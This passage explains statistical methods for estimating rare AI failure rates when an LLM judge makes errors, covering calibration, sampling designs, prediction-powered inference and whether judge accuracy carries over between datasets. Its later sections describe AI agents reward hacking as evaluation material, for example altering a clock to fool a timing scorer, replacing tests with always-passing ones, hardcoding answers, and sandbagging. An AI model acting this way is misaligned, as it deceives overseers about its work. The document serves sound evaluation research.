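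Lee and colleagues use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed for small validation samples. It adds one flagged and one unflagged item to each labelled group before the calculation, so that a group without errors does not imply an error rate of exactly zero. Flor and colleagues compared this interval with older ones on about a million simulated data sets. The older intervals contained the true prevalence far too rarely, while the Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian one performed as intended. However, the simulated prevalences were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so few were close to a failure rate of 0.1%.

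An interval with good coverage can also be uninformative. Suppose the judge in the running example flags 2 of 500 labelled non-failures and 80 of 100 labelled failures. The Lang–Reiczigel interval for θ then runs from 0% to 0.83%. If all 290 flags were right, θ would be 0.73%, so the 500 labels rule out almost none of the values that were possible given the flag count alone.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend using Bayesian inference to carry uncertainty about a test's error rates into the prevalence estimate. This assigns zero probability to impossible rates, so the estimate doesn't need truncating. But with so little information about α, the result depends heavily on the evaluator's prior for θ.

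### Auditing transcripts or calibrating the judge

Experts who can label a few thousand transcripts could skip the judge, read randomly chosen transcripts from the main set and count the failures. With B labels, the variance of this direct audit is θ(1 − θ)/B. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare it with spending the labels on measuring the judge's errors. Their *label-efficiency ratio*, η (eta), is the number of labels a direct audit needs divided by the number that calibration needs for the same variance:

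η = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]²

Calibration needs fewer labels if the ratio η is above 1, assuming that the judge scores an unlimited number of transcripts at no cost and that the evaluator divides the labels between failures and non-failures in the best possible proportion. Choi and colleagues also count correct answers instead of failures, but exchanging the two classes leaves η unchanged.

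In the running example, η is about 0.13, so calibration needs about eight times as many gold labels as a direct audit. For a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, a direct audit needs about 1,000 labels, while calibration needs labels for about 7,900 non-failures and 45 failures.

Even this comparison makes calibration look better than it is, because Choi and colleagues leave out the work of finding the failures. At a rate of 0.1%, experts would have to read about 45,000 random transcripts to find 45 failures. Known non-failures may be easier to get. The Santa Clara researchers could use old blood samples because nobody had the disease when the samples were taken. Similarly, an evaluator studying calculator hacking could use conversations in which the model had no browser tool, provided the judge errs as often on them as on other conversations.

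If the evaluator instead labels a random sample of transcripts for calibration, failures make up only a share θ of the labels. The ratio then becomes

θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [θs(1 − s) + (1 − θ)α(1 − α)]

Lee and colleagues derive the corresponding break-even condition for large samples. Feng and colleagues' condition for certifying a model reduces to the same one when the true failure rate equals the limit. Either way of choosing the labels gives the same verdict in the running example, but the results diverge as the judge's false-positive rate falls. With θ = 0.1% and s = 0.8, the ratios are:

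| False-positive rate α | False flags in the main set | Ratio, best split of labels | Ratio, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.05% | 25 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 50 | 3.8 |

Calibration needs fewer labels than a direct audit when α is well below θ. At α = 0.01%, a tenth of the failure rate, it needs between a sixth and two-fifths as many. With a random sample, however, calibration reduces the number of labels by a factor of at most about s/(1 − s), which is 4 here, because the sample contains too few failures to measure sensitivity well.

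Precision gives a quick check on a judge, because the formula implies that η can exceed 1 only if precision is above 1/(1 + s), where s is the judge's sensitivity. This threshold is 56% for a sensitivity of 0.8 and never less than 50%, so a judge whose flags are mostly false alarms cannot pass at any failure rate. The judge in the running example has a precision of 14%, so it fails.

The required accuracy also depends strongly on the failure rate θ. For a judge that is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, Lee and colleagues' condition requires about 85% accuracy when θ is 50% and about 99.9% when θ is 0.1%.

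Choi and colleagues calculated the ratio η for eight language models, each judging the answers of the other seven. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its ratio was 0.25. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no pair had a ratio above 1. GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers on that test but also 40% of incorrect ones.

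The cost of running the judge can cancel out a small saving in human labels. For the six pairs that passed, the break-even price of a human label ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55, and calibration was cheaper only above that price.

Neither outcome is rare in these tests, since GPT-5.5 answered about 19% of the MMLU-Pro questions incorrectly and GPT-5.4 nano about 59%. The 6 in 56 figure therefore doesn't predict how judges of rare failures will perform. Those judges face a stricter requirement but may also have far lower false-positive rates. Stamatis and colleagues tested a judge on conversations with the Ash chatbot, where 1% of the sample was positive. Its ratio is about 1.2 if its observed sensitivity of 100% is right, but about 0.3 if its sensitivity is 54%, the lower end of the interval.

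Both ratios use calibration labels only as information about the judge. If the labelled transcripts are a random sample from the main set, they also provide a direct estimate of how many transcripts in that set are failures. Methods such as prediction-powered inference use both kinds of information.

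## Internal validation with few positive cases

When failures are rare, a random subset of the main set provides little information about the judge's sensitivity or the failure rate. In the running example, 500 randomly chosen transcripts have a 61% chance of containing no failures, a 30% chance of containing one, and a 9% chance of containing two or more.

If the subset contains no failures, the evaluator cannot estimate the judge's sensitivity, and if it contains one, the estimate is either 0% or 100%. A direct count can give a failure rate of 0% or 0.2%, but never the true 0.1%. The textbook 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contains only zero when the subset has no failures, so it misses the true rate at least 61% of the time. The rule of three still works in that case and gives an upper bound of 0.6%.

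### Choosing transcripts by the judge's verdict

About 1 in 7 flagged transcripts is a failure, compared with about 1 in 5,000 unflagged ones, so experts find failures much faster among the flagged transcripts. In *two-phase sampling*, the judge first scores every transcript, and the evaluator then uses the scores to decide which ones get gold labels.

Medical researchers use the same design to audit patient databases. *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (Lotspeich, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) describes an HIV clinic in Nashville that checks the records of all its roughly 4,000 patients, which costs more than $60,000 a year. At that price, checking the records of all 50,000 patients in an international HIV network would cost about $750,000, so the network's auditors check only some of them.

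Suppose the evaluator labels all 290 flagged transcripts and a random 500 of the 49,710 unflagged ones. A simple average of these 790 labels would greatly overstate the failure rate, because flagged transcripts make up 37% of the sample and 0.6% of the main set. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by counting each labelled transcript as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A flagged transcript counts once and an unflagged one counts 99.4 times:

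estimated θ = (failures among the flagged + 99.4 × failures in the unflagged sample) / 50,000

This estimate is right on average, but any single result takes one of a few widely spaced values. About 90% of the time, the 500 unflagged transcripts contain none of the 10 missed failures, and the estimate is 0.08%. If they contain one, the estimate is 0.28%. The standard error is 0.063 percentage points, compared with 0.11 for 790 labels spread at random over the main set. Random labelling would need about 2,500 labels to reach the same standard error.

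*Neyman allocation* is the standard rule for dividing labels between groups. It gives each group a number of labels proportional to

(the group's share of all transcripts) × (the standard deviation of the gold labels within the group).

In the running example, these products are 0.0058 × 0.345 = 0.0020 for the flagged group and 0.9942 × 0.0142 = 0.0141 for the unflagged group. Of 790 labels, about 98 should therefore go to flagged transcripts and 692 to unflagged ones. Most labels go to unflagged transcripts because there are 171 times as many of them, even though each flagged transcript is 24 times as likely to get a label. This allocation lowers the standard error only slightly, to 0.057 points, and the evaluator no longer gets a complete list of the failures that the judge caught.

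The rule also depends on the failure rate among unflagged transcripts, which the evaluator does not know. Lotspeich and colleagues have the same problem when estimating odds ratios, so they sample in waves and use rough values from an early wave to plan the next. But when failures are rare, an early wave may contain no missed failures. The estimated standard deviation of the unflagged group is then zero, and the rule assigns that group no further labels. Lotspeich and colleagues require a minimum number of labels in every group, for example 10. In the running example, however, only about one in 500 samples of 10 unflagged transcripts would include a missed failure, so the evaluator has to plan with an assumed miss rate instead.

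Weighting can also use predictions. Hait (2026), in *Orthogonal Validation-Augmented Cox Regression with Internally Validated Failure Indicators*, considers medical records in which experts have checked only some of the recorded events. Every record contributes a predicted probability that the event was real, and each checked record adds the weighted difference between the truth and its prediction. In simulations of a Cox model, the resulting estimates had about 38% less variance than those from plain weighting. A yes-or-no verdict that already defines the groups would add no further information as a prediction, but a judge's graded score could.

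### The cost of bounding missed failures

Reviewing the 290 flagged transcripts gives the judge's precision exactly. Ruling out missed failures takes far more labels. If experts find no failures in a sample of 500 unflagged transcripts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/500 on the failure rate among all unflagged transcripts, so the judge could still have missed about 300 failures. The next table shows how the bounds change with more labels, assuming that none of the labelled unflagged transcripts is a failure.

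| Unflagged transcripts labelled | Most missed failures | Highest θ | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 298 | 0.68% | 12% |
| 1,500 | 99 | 0.28% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 30 | 0.14% | 57% |
| 15,000 | 10 | 0.10% | 80% |

Lowering the bound to 10 missed failures thus takes about 15,000 labels. That is almost a third of the unflagged transcripts, and adjusting the rule of three to account for this reduces the number to about 13,000. A sample that large would also probably include at least one failure, since it would contain about three of the 10 that the judge actually missed.

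Two-phase sampling improves the estimate of θ more than it improves the upper bound. Labeling 290 flagged transcripts and 500 unflagged ones, with no failures found among the unflagged, gives a bound of 0.68%. Labeling 790 transcripts chosen at random from the main set would instead give a bound of 0.38% if the sample contained no failures (a 45% chance), or 0.60% if it contained one. Reviewing the flagged transcripts proves that at least 40 failures exist, but it uses labels that could have tightened the bound on missed failures.

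Lotspeich and Manschot (2026), in *Two-Phase Validation Sampling via Principal Components to Improve Efficiency in Multi-Model Estimation*, point out that some statistical methods, such as multiple imputation, allow researchers to give certain items no chance of selection. These methods use a model to fill in the missing data. If an evaluator skipped all the unflagged transcripts, the model would have to supply the number of missed failures, which the evaluator doesn't know.

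A graded score helps if most missed failures came close to being flagged. Suppose that 8 of the 10 missed failures are among the 1,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. The evaluator could label all 290 flagged transcripts, 250 of those 1,000, and 250 of the rest. The standard error would fall from 0.063 to 0.041 points with the same number of labels, 790. If the judge gave the missed failures low scores, the scores would not help find them.

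### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines a random set of gold labels with the judge's verdicts on everything else. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, describe it as a prediction average plus a correction. In the running example it has three steps:

1. Average the judge's verdicts over the main set, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. The result is 0.58%.
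2. For each labelled transcript, subtract the judge's verdict from the gold label. The difference is −1 for a false flag, +1 for a missed failure and 0 if the two agree.
3. Average these differences and add the result to the judge's average.

The correction averages −0.48 percentage points, which brings the average estimate to the true 0.1%. The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, because the labelled transcripts are a random sample and so give an unbiased estimate of the judge's average error. In a single evaluation, though, the correction can be far off. If the 500 labelled transcripts contain two false flags and no missed failures, the correction is −0.40 points and the estimate is 0.18%. With three false flags and no missed failures, the estimate is −0.02%.

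The standard error of PPI is 0.32 percentage points here, more than twice the 0.14 points from counting failures in the same 500 transcripts and ignoring the judge, because the false flags add more noise than the true flags remove. The variance formula from Song and colleagues implies that, when the main set is much larger than the labelled sample, PPI with a yes-or-no judge beats the plain count only if the judge's precision exceeds the failure rate among unflagged transcripts by more than 50 percentage points. The judge in the example has a precision of 14%, which is far too low to meet this condition.

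A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimated θ = gold average + λ × (judge's average on the main set − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 0 gives the plain count, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. The best weight here is 0.138, the precision minus the failure rate among unflagged transcripts. This weight reduces the variance by a proportion close to sensitivity times precision, or 0.8 × 0.138 = 11%. About 60 extra gold labels would reduce it by the same amount. Switching to another method would not raise this limit. Shen and colleagues cite a proof that PPI++ has the same large-sample variance as unconstrained maximum likelihood and a third method designed to be as efficient as possible. Improving the judge would help more than changing the formula, since a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would reduce the variance by 71%.

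Even the 11% assumes that the evaluator knows the best λ. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for normally distributed data with n labels, PPI++ then beats the plain count only if the correlation between predictions and true values exceeds 1/√(n − 2). At 500 labels this threshold is 0.045, which the judge in the example exceeds with a correlation of 0.33.

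PPI++ needs many more labels to be useful when the labels are yes-or-no and positives are rare. Mani and colleagues also derive an exact variance, for any kind of data, for a version of PPI++ that estimates λ on each half of the labels and applies it to the other half. In the running example with 500 labels, their formula gives this version a standard error of 0.17 points, compared with 0.14 for the plain count. It needs about 2,800 labels before it improves on the plain count.

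The confidence intervals can also be too narrow. If the labelled sample contains no failures, the estimated λ, the estimated failure rate and the standard error are all zero. The evaluator in the example would therefore report a rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty, 61% of the time. More generally, Mani and colleagues show that the usual PPI++ interval, which uses all the labels both to choose λ and to estimate the rate, is too narrow in small samples. On protein data where the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time.

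Stratified PPI applies the same correction within groups, often defined by the judge's confidence, and then averages the group estimates, weighted by group size. If the only groups are flagged and unflagged, the judge's verdict is constant within each, so the method reduces to the weighted count from two-phase sampling.

### Letting a model choose the labels

Active methods choose transcripts one at a time. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that predicts the probability p of a positive label for every item. The method spreads half of the selection probability evenly across items and the other half in proportion to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which is largest when the model is least certain. It updates the model after each new label where possible, and uses inverse-probability weights to correct for the uneven selection.

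Wu and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. One contains 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 are fraudulent, a rate of about 0.16% that is close to the failure rate in the running example. With a budget of 2.5% of the transactions, or about 3,560 labels, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate this often:

| Method | How it chooses labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Active Inference | By uncertainty, from all remaining items | 64.6% |
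| Prediction-Powered Active Testing | By a related rule, from all remaining items | 63.4% |
| Sequential Active Inference | By uncertainty, in a fixed order without going back | 82.0% |
| PPI | At random | 92.1% |
| Plain count | At random | 92.1% |

Wu and colleagues suspect that the initial model's confident mistakes made the problem worse. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability of fraud below 1%, so these could have a low chance of selection. At the lowest chance the method allows, one such fraud would count for about 80 transactions, more than a third of the true total. A sample without any of these frauds tends to give too low an estimate and too small a standard error, so the interval is too low and too narrow.

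The same methods had close to 95% coverage on the other seven datasets, and Pro-Active Inference was more precise than random sampling on five of those. The poor coverage on the fraud data may therefore be due more to the rarity of fraud than to active selection in general. A random sample of 3,560 transactions contains between five and six frauds on average. An evaluator with 500 labels and a failure rate of 0.1% would find only 0.5 failures on average, so standard intervals will probably have even worse coverage.

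### Constrained maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the values of θ, s and α that make the observed data most probable. The data are the counts of the four combinations of gold label and verdict in the labelled sample, plus the number of flags in the rest of the main set. With few labels, this method can give implausible values for the judge's error rates. Shen and colleagues prevent this by restricting s and α to set ranges. By default, these are 75% credible intervals from the labelled sample, assuming beforehand that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

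The basic method reduced mean square error by up to roughly 9% against the strongest competitor, and a version that splits the transcripts into three groups by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to roughly 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Because mean square error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, achieving the same reductions with the competitor would take about 10% more labels for the basic method's gain and 43% more for the three-group version's.

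The evidence for truly rare failures is much weaker. The main synthetic tests use failure rates of 40% to 60%, and a separate check of extreme cases goes down to 1%, which is ten times the rate in the running example. That check used an excellent judge (s = 0.99, α = 0.01) that had scored 10,000 unlabelled items. The table shows the reported errors in percentage points, alongside the error expected from binomial sampling when estimating the failure rate from the gold labels alone.

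| Gold labels | Constrained maximum likelihood | Plain count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.1 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 1.0 |

At a true rate of 1%, the constrained method was six to eight times less accurate than the plain count, which ignores the judge. Its average estimate was only about 2%, so the large errors probably come from a few of the 1,000 simulated evaluations in which the estimate was far off. At a true rate of 2%, with the same judge and 100 labels, the method was slightly better than the plain count, so it is unstable near zero but not uniformly bad.

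The constraints help so little because they come from the same few labels. Suppose 500 random labels in the running example include no failures and two false flags. The range for s is then 12.5% to 87.5%, the same range the evaluator assumed before seeing any data, and the range for α is about 0.2% to 1.0%. An α of 0.58% could explain every flag in the main set, so the most likely value of θ is zero.

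According to the variance formulas in Shen and colleagues, an evaluator with 500 gold labels who also knew the judge's s and α exactly would have 92% less variance than the plain count, compared with 11% less for one who had to estimate them from the labels.

### What random selection guarantees

Internal validation partly makes up for its disadvantages by needing no transportability assumption, as long as the evaluator selects the labelled transcripts at random. This holds even if the judge is less accurate on some kinds of transcript than on others. Hait's method, for example, needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity, because the researcher sets the selection probabilities and so knows them.

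This protection depends on experts labelling all the randomly drawn transcripts. If they skip the hard ones, and those contain more failures, the labels no longer represent the main set. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of a missing label depended on the outcome, every method they tested was biased, including using gold labels alone.

The evaluator also has to validate the judge on labels that were not used to develop it. Song and colleagues show with housing data that using the same observations to train a model and to correct its predictions makes confidence intervals too narrow. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt after reading its mistakes on 500 transcripts should measure the new judge on fresh transcripts.

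### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Evaluators often run a model many times on each prompt, and runs of the same prompt tend to fail together. Shen and colleagues' formulas, the rule of three and the binomial intervals all assume independent samples.

Suppose the 50,000 transcripts are 100 runs of each of 500 prompts, and five of the prompts produce ten failures each, for all 50 failures. If experts label one run of every prompt, they have a 41% chance of finding at least one failure, about the same as with independent transcripts. If they instead label all 100 runs of five random prompts, they have only a 5% chance of finding any, and when they do, their estimated failure rate is at least 2%, or at least twenty times the true rate. When they find none, the rule of three would wrongly bound the failure rate at 0.6%, because five prompts without a failure are compatible with up to 45% of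 prompts being able to cause one.

Spreading the labels across prompts solves this problem if the evaluator cares only about these 50,000 transcripts. It doesn't solve it if the evaluator wants the failure rate on similar prompts that the model has not yet seen. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same prompt. In this example ρ is about 0.1, so the design effect is about 11. The 50,000 transcripts therefore provide as much information about new prompts as roughly 4,600 independent transcripts.

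This uncertainty would remain even if every transcript had a perfect gold label. The 95% interval for θ is about 0.07% to 0.13% if the evaluator treats the 50 failures as independent, but about 0.03% to 0.23% if the evaluator treats them as five failing prompts. To get an interval that accounts for failures clustering within prompts, the evaluator can resample whole prompts instead of single transcripts, although five failing prompts are few even for this method.

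The judge's mistakes can cluster in the same way. It might flag every failure on four of the prompts and miss all ten on the fifth, perhaps because that prompt leads to a kind of deception it does not detect. Its sensitivity on this main set would still be 80%, but that estimate would be based on five prompts and could be very different on the next set.

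## External validation and whether judge accuracy carries over

External validation avoids the shortage of failures in a random sample because the evaluator can collect failures from elsewhere or produce them on purpose. With as few as 100 failures, estimating the judge's sensitivity adds almost no uncertainty to θ, provided the judge catches these failures as often as those in the main set.

### Sources of external failures

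Older models and other evaluations can supply natural failures. *MALT* (2025), a dataset from the evaluation organisation METR, contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, a model tried, unprompted, to get around its task's constraints, which METR calls generalised reward hacking. Everyday use is another possible source. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for misbehaviour in 8,600 transcripts from a public dataset of real coding sessions.

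These failures are real, but a newer model may fail in ways that an older one did not. The correct label can also depend on the model. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that one agent may fail a dangerous-capability test by mistake while another fails it deliberately, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. A gold label for the first agent would be wrong for the second, even if the transcripts looked the same.

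A judge's measured sensitivity also depends on how researchers found the failures in the test set. If they used the judge itself, its measured sensitivity would be 100%, because the failures it missed would never enter the set. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built a test called HackBench from transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for natural cases of reward hacking, and humans audited the candidates. This is a sensible way to find rare failures, but measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's sensitivity on those cases would overestimate it.

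Researchers can also stage failures. METR prompted models to sabotage or refuse tasks and collected 1,505 such runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the sandbagging runs. The models often mentioned that they were following instructions, so METR had another model edit those remarks out of the reasoning. A judge's sensitivity on these transcripts may partly reflect one model's behavior and the style of the edits.

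Training a model to misbehave can also produce mislabelled failures. According to *Did you lie?* (2026), models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about, so some of their "lies" may be sincere mistakes. Suppose that a fifth of the external failures are such mistakes, and the running judge flags them at its usual rate of 0.5% for non-failures. The judge's sensitivity would appear to be 0.64 instead of 0.8, and the evaluator would estimate θ at 0.125% instead of 0.1%. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers still lack the reliably labelled examples of strategic deception they need.

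Finally, researchers can write failures into existing transcripts. Li and colleagues did this because their agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it, and the natural hacks covered only a few types. They inserted commands that carried out a chosen hack into an honest transcript, then changed the later outputs that the hack would have affected. HackBench has 128 transcripts made this way and 41 with natural hacks. The method shows exactly which commands are part of the hack, but the agent's own later commands stay the same, so the agent never reacts to the hack. (Evaluators can also produce failures by changing how a model samples its output.)

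### What has to stay the same

*Exposure measurement error correction in longitudinal studies with discrete outcomes* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls an external study transportable if the relationship between true and mismeasured values is the same as in the main study. For a yes-or-no judge, that relationship can be described in two ways. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe how often the judge flags a transcript, given whether it is truly a failure, while precision and the failure rate among unflagged transcripts describe how often a transcript is a failure, given the judge's verdict.

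The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the first pair, s and α, to be the same in both sets. They can be the same even when the failure rates differ, provided that failures are equally easy to recognise in both sets and non-failures are equally easy to clear. Precision must then differ between the sets, because it falls as failures become rarer.

Here is the running judge on an external set in which 10% of transcripts are failures, and on the main set:

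| | External set, θ = 10% | Main set, θ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 95% | 14% |
| Failure rate among unflagged transcripts | 2.2% | 0.02% |

An evaluator who applied the precision from external validation to the 290 flags in the main set would estimate that about 275 were real failures, but only 40 are.

Lee and colleagues compare several estimators on this basis. The next table applies their comparison to the running example, where the true rate is 0.1%. It assumes the external set is large enough that sampling error doesn't matter.

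| Method | What must match in the two sets | Estimate if external θ is 10% | Estimate if external θ is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| External gold labels alone | Failure rate | 10% | 50% |
| Prediction-powered inference | Average difference between gold label and verdict | 2.1% | 10.3% |
| Failure rates among flagged and unflagged transcripts | Both failure rates | 2.7% | 17.2% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |

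Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation. They fixed the true rate at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set, without changing the judge's error rates. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. Strictly speaking, it has a small bias because s and α are estimated from a finite sample. In the running example, with 100 labelled failures and 500 labelled non-failures, this bias is about 0.001 percentage points, or 1% of θ.

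The result means that an evaluator cannot add staged failures to a random sample from the main set and use the same formula for prediction-powered inference. It does not count against using the method with the random sample alone, where the failure rates match by design.

Epidemiologists had already made the same distinction for errors in measuring an exposure. Edwards, Cole and Fox (2020) simulated a study of 600 children with kidney disease in *Flexibly Accounting for Exposure Misclassification With External Validation Data*, where a test misclassified some children's kidney function. The usual method, multiple imputation, uses validation data to estimate how likely a child with a given test result is to have low function. Their *reparameterized imputation* instead uses the validation data to estimate the test's sensitivity and specificity, then applies Bayes' theorem to calculate those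 probabilities for the main study.

About 40% of the children in the main study had low kidney function. When the researchers varied this share from 25% to 90% in the external data, the usual method became biased but the reparameterized one did not. The reparameterized method was less precise, however. With matching shares, 150 external children, full external data, and a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, the root mean square error for the difference in risk was 12.7 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the usual method.

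### Small mismatches in the false-positive rate

Assuming that s and α are transportable is still a strong assumption, particularly for α, because errors in α distort the corrected rate far more than errors in s do. The table shows what happens in the running example if the evaluator takes one wrong value from an external set.

| External value | True value in the main set | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
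| s = 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.08% |
| s = 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.13% |
| α = 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.23% |
| α = 0.6% | 0.5% | −0.03% |

To keep the error in θ below a tenth of its value, the external α would have to lie between about 0.492% and 0.508%. Few evaluators could justify that much confidence in data from another model or task.

Almost every transcript in a random sample of the main set is a non-failure, so the evaluator can measure the false-positive rate there and use external data only for sensitivity. Alternatively, experts can review the transcripts the judge flags in the main set to measure precision, and combine that with the sensitivity measured on external data.

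Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails if something other than whether a response is a failure affects the judge and differs between the sets, such as response length, style or type of prompt. Suppose that the running judge wrongly flags 0.2% of short non-failures and 0.8% of long ones. If half of the main set is short, its overall false-positive rate is 0.5%. If 80% of the external set is short, its false-positive rate is 0.32%, and the corrected failure rate is 0.33%, more than three times the true rate. This error arises even though the judge is equally accurate on transcripts of the same length in both sets, because the sets contain different proportions of short and long transcripts.

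### The objection from staged failures

The main argument against external sensitivity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural failures are scarce, so most external failures are staged.
2. Staged failures are more blatant than natural ones.
3. Judges catch blatant failures more often than subtle ones.
4. The sensitivity learned from staged failures is therefore too high, and the corrected failure rate is too low.

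Medical researchers call the general problem *spectrum bias*, which occurs when they study a diagnostic test on a different range of people from those it is meant for. *Questioning causality on sex, gender and COVID-19* (2021) cites evidence that case-control studies of diagnostic tests give higher estimates of both sensitivity and specificity. These studies compare people who have the disease with people who do not, so they can leave out the borderline cases that doctors see in practice.

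Natural failures are scarce for some behaviours. METR found no unprompted examples of most kinds of sandbagging, including the most severe. Reward hacking is an exception. METR had to rely on natural cases of it because prompting models to do it did not work well.

Some evidence suggests that staged failures are more blatant than natural ones, but this is not always true. METR says its prompted examples are often obvious and warns that monitors may be less accurate in reality than on its data. However, Li and colleagues designed their inserted hacks to be covert, and natural failures can be blatant. In one MALT transcript, an agent asked to speed up a program altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The judge, o4-mini, gave this transcript a suspicion score of 0, so a judge can miss even a blatant failure.

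Some direct evidence suggests that subtle failures are harder to catch. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge thousands of transcripts in which agents exploited flaws in their tasks. When the researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning to remove open mentions of hacking, detection fell most for exploits that resembled legitimate work. For these exploits, *AUROC* fell by a modest 0.03 to 0.04. AUROC is the probability that the judge scores a random failure higher than a random non-failure, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

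The conclusion also holds only if the false-positive rate is right, a condition the argument omits. If the evaluator takes both rates from a staged set with unusually clean non-failures, the two errors push the estimate in opposite directions. With an external sensitivity of 0.95 and an external false-positive rate of 0.3%, the running example gives an estimate of 0.30%, three times too high. If the evaluator measures the false-positive rate internally, the objection holds, but the error is limited. The estimate is then roughly θ times the true sensitivity divided by the staged sensitivity. A judge that catches 90% of staged failures and 45% of natural ones would give an estimate of about half the true rate.

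### How much accuracy changes in practice

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges of reward hacking on 5,021 prompts with responses from six datasets. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long transcripts of agents using tools. The four strongest judges with results on all six datasets had a sensitivity 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE than on the other four datasets.

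If the running judge's sensitivity were 0.8 on an external set and lower by that amount on the main set, the corrected failure rate would be about a third too low. Quan and colleagues treat the gap as an association, because the datasets differ in task, length, type of hack and how the failures were produced. The weakest judge, GPT-5 Nano, was 9.4 points more accurate on MALT and TRACE, so an evaluator cannot apply the same adjustment to every judge.

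Accuracy also varies with the kind of failure, so a judge's sensitivity to one kind of external failure is a poor guide to its sensitivity to another. The same four judges were 98% to 100% accurate on reward tampering, such as replacing a test with one that always passes, but 79% to 92% accurate on evaluation gaming, such as hardcoding the expected answers. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with humans on whether an agent had kept its environment intact, but did poorly at judging whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log.

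Training a judge on one kind of data can make it less accurate on another. When Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to detect reward hacking in free-form answers, its AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.997 on those answers but fell from 0.59 to 0.45 on multiple-choice ones. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers instead raised the AUROC on those to 0.999 and lowered it on free-form answers to 0.49. An evaluator who validated either judge only on the format it was trained on would think it nearly perfect.

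*Terminal Wrench* reports that the judge's ability to detect exploits varied with the model that produced them. When the judge could see only actions and their results, exploits by Gemini 3.1 Pro were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.88. Exploits by GPT-5.4 were the easiest to detect in every version of the transcripts. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, so it is unclear whether its exploits were more obvious or it was better at recognising its own.

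*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied judges of harmful answers, using 6,642 human labels across four models and five attack methods. The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and up to 58% accurate on Gemma-27B's. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack.

These figures understate how well the judges would do on ordinary transcripts. The researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which removes most of the easy non-failures, and then balanced harmful and harmless answers for this comparison. The figures show that accuracy on difficult cases varies with the model and the attack, but they cannot be used to estimate a false-positive rate for a main set.

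The information available to the judge can affect its accuracy as much as the model that produced the transcript. In *Terminal Wrench*, the judge caught 82% of exploits at a false-positive rate of 5% when it saw the agent's full reasoning, but 44% when all of the agent's commentary was removed. An evaluator who measured sensitivity with the reasoning and then judged a main set without the commentary would estimate about half the true failure rate, if the false-positive rate remained at 5%. METR found that hiding the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking but reduced the detection of sandbagging. However, METR had only a few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning, and it hid only the reasoning, whereas *Terminal Wrench* removed everything the agent wrote apart from its actions.

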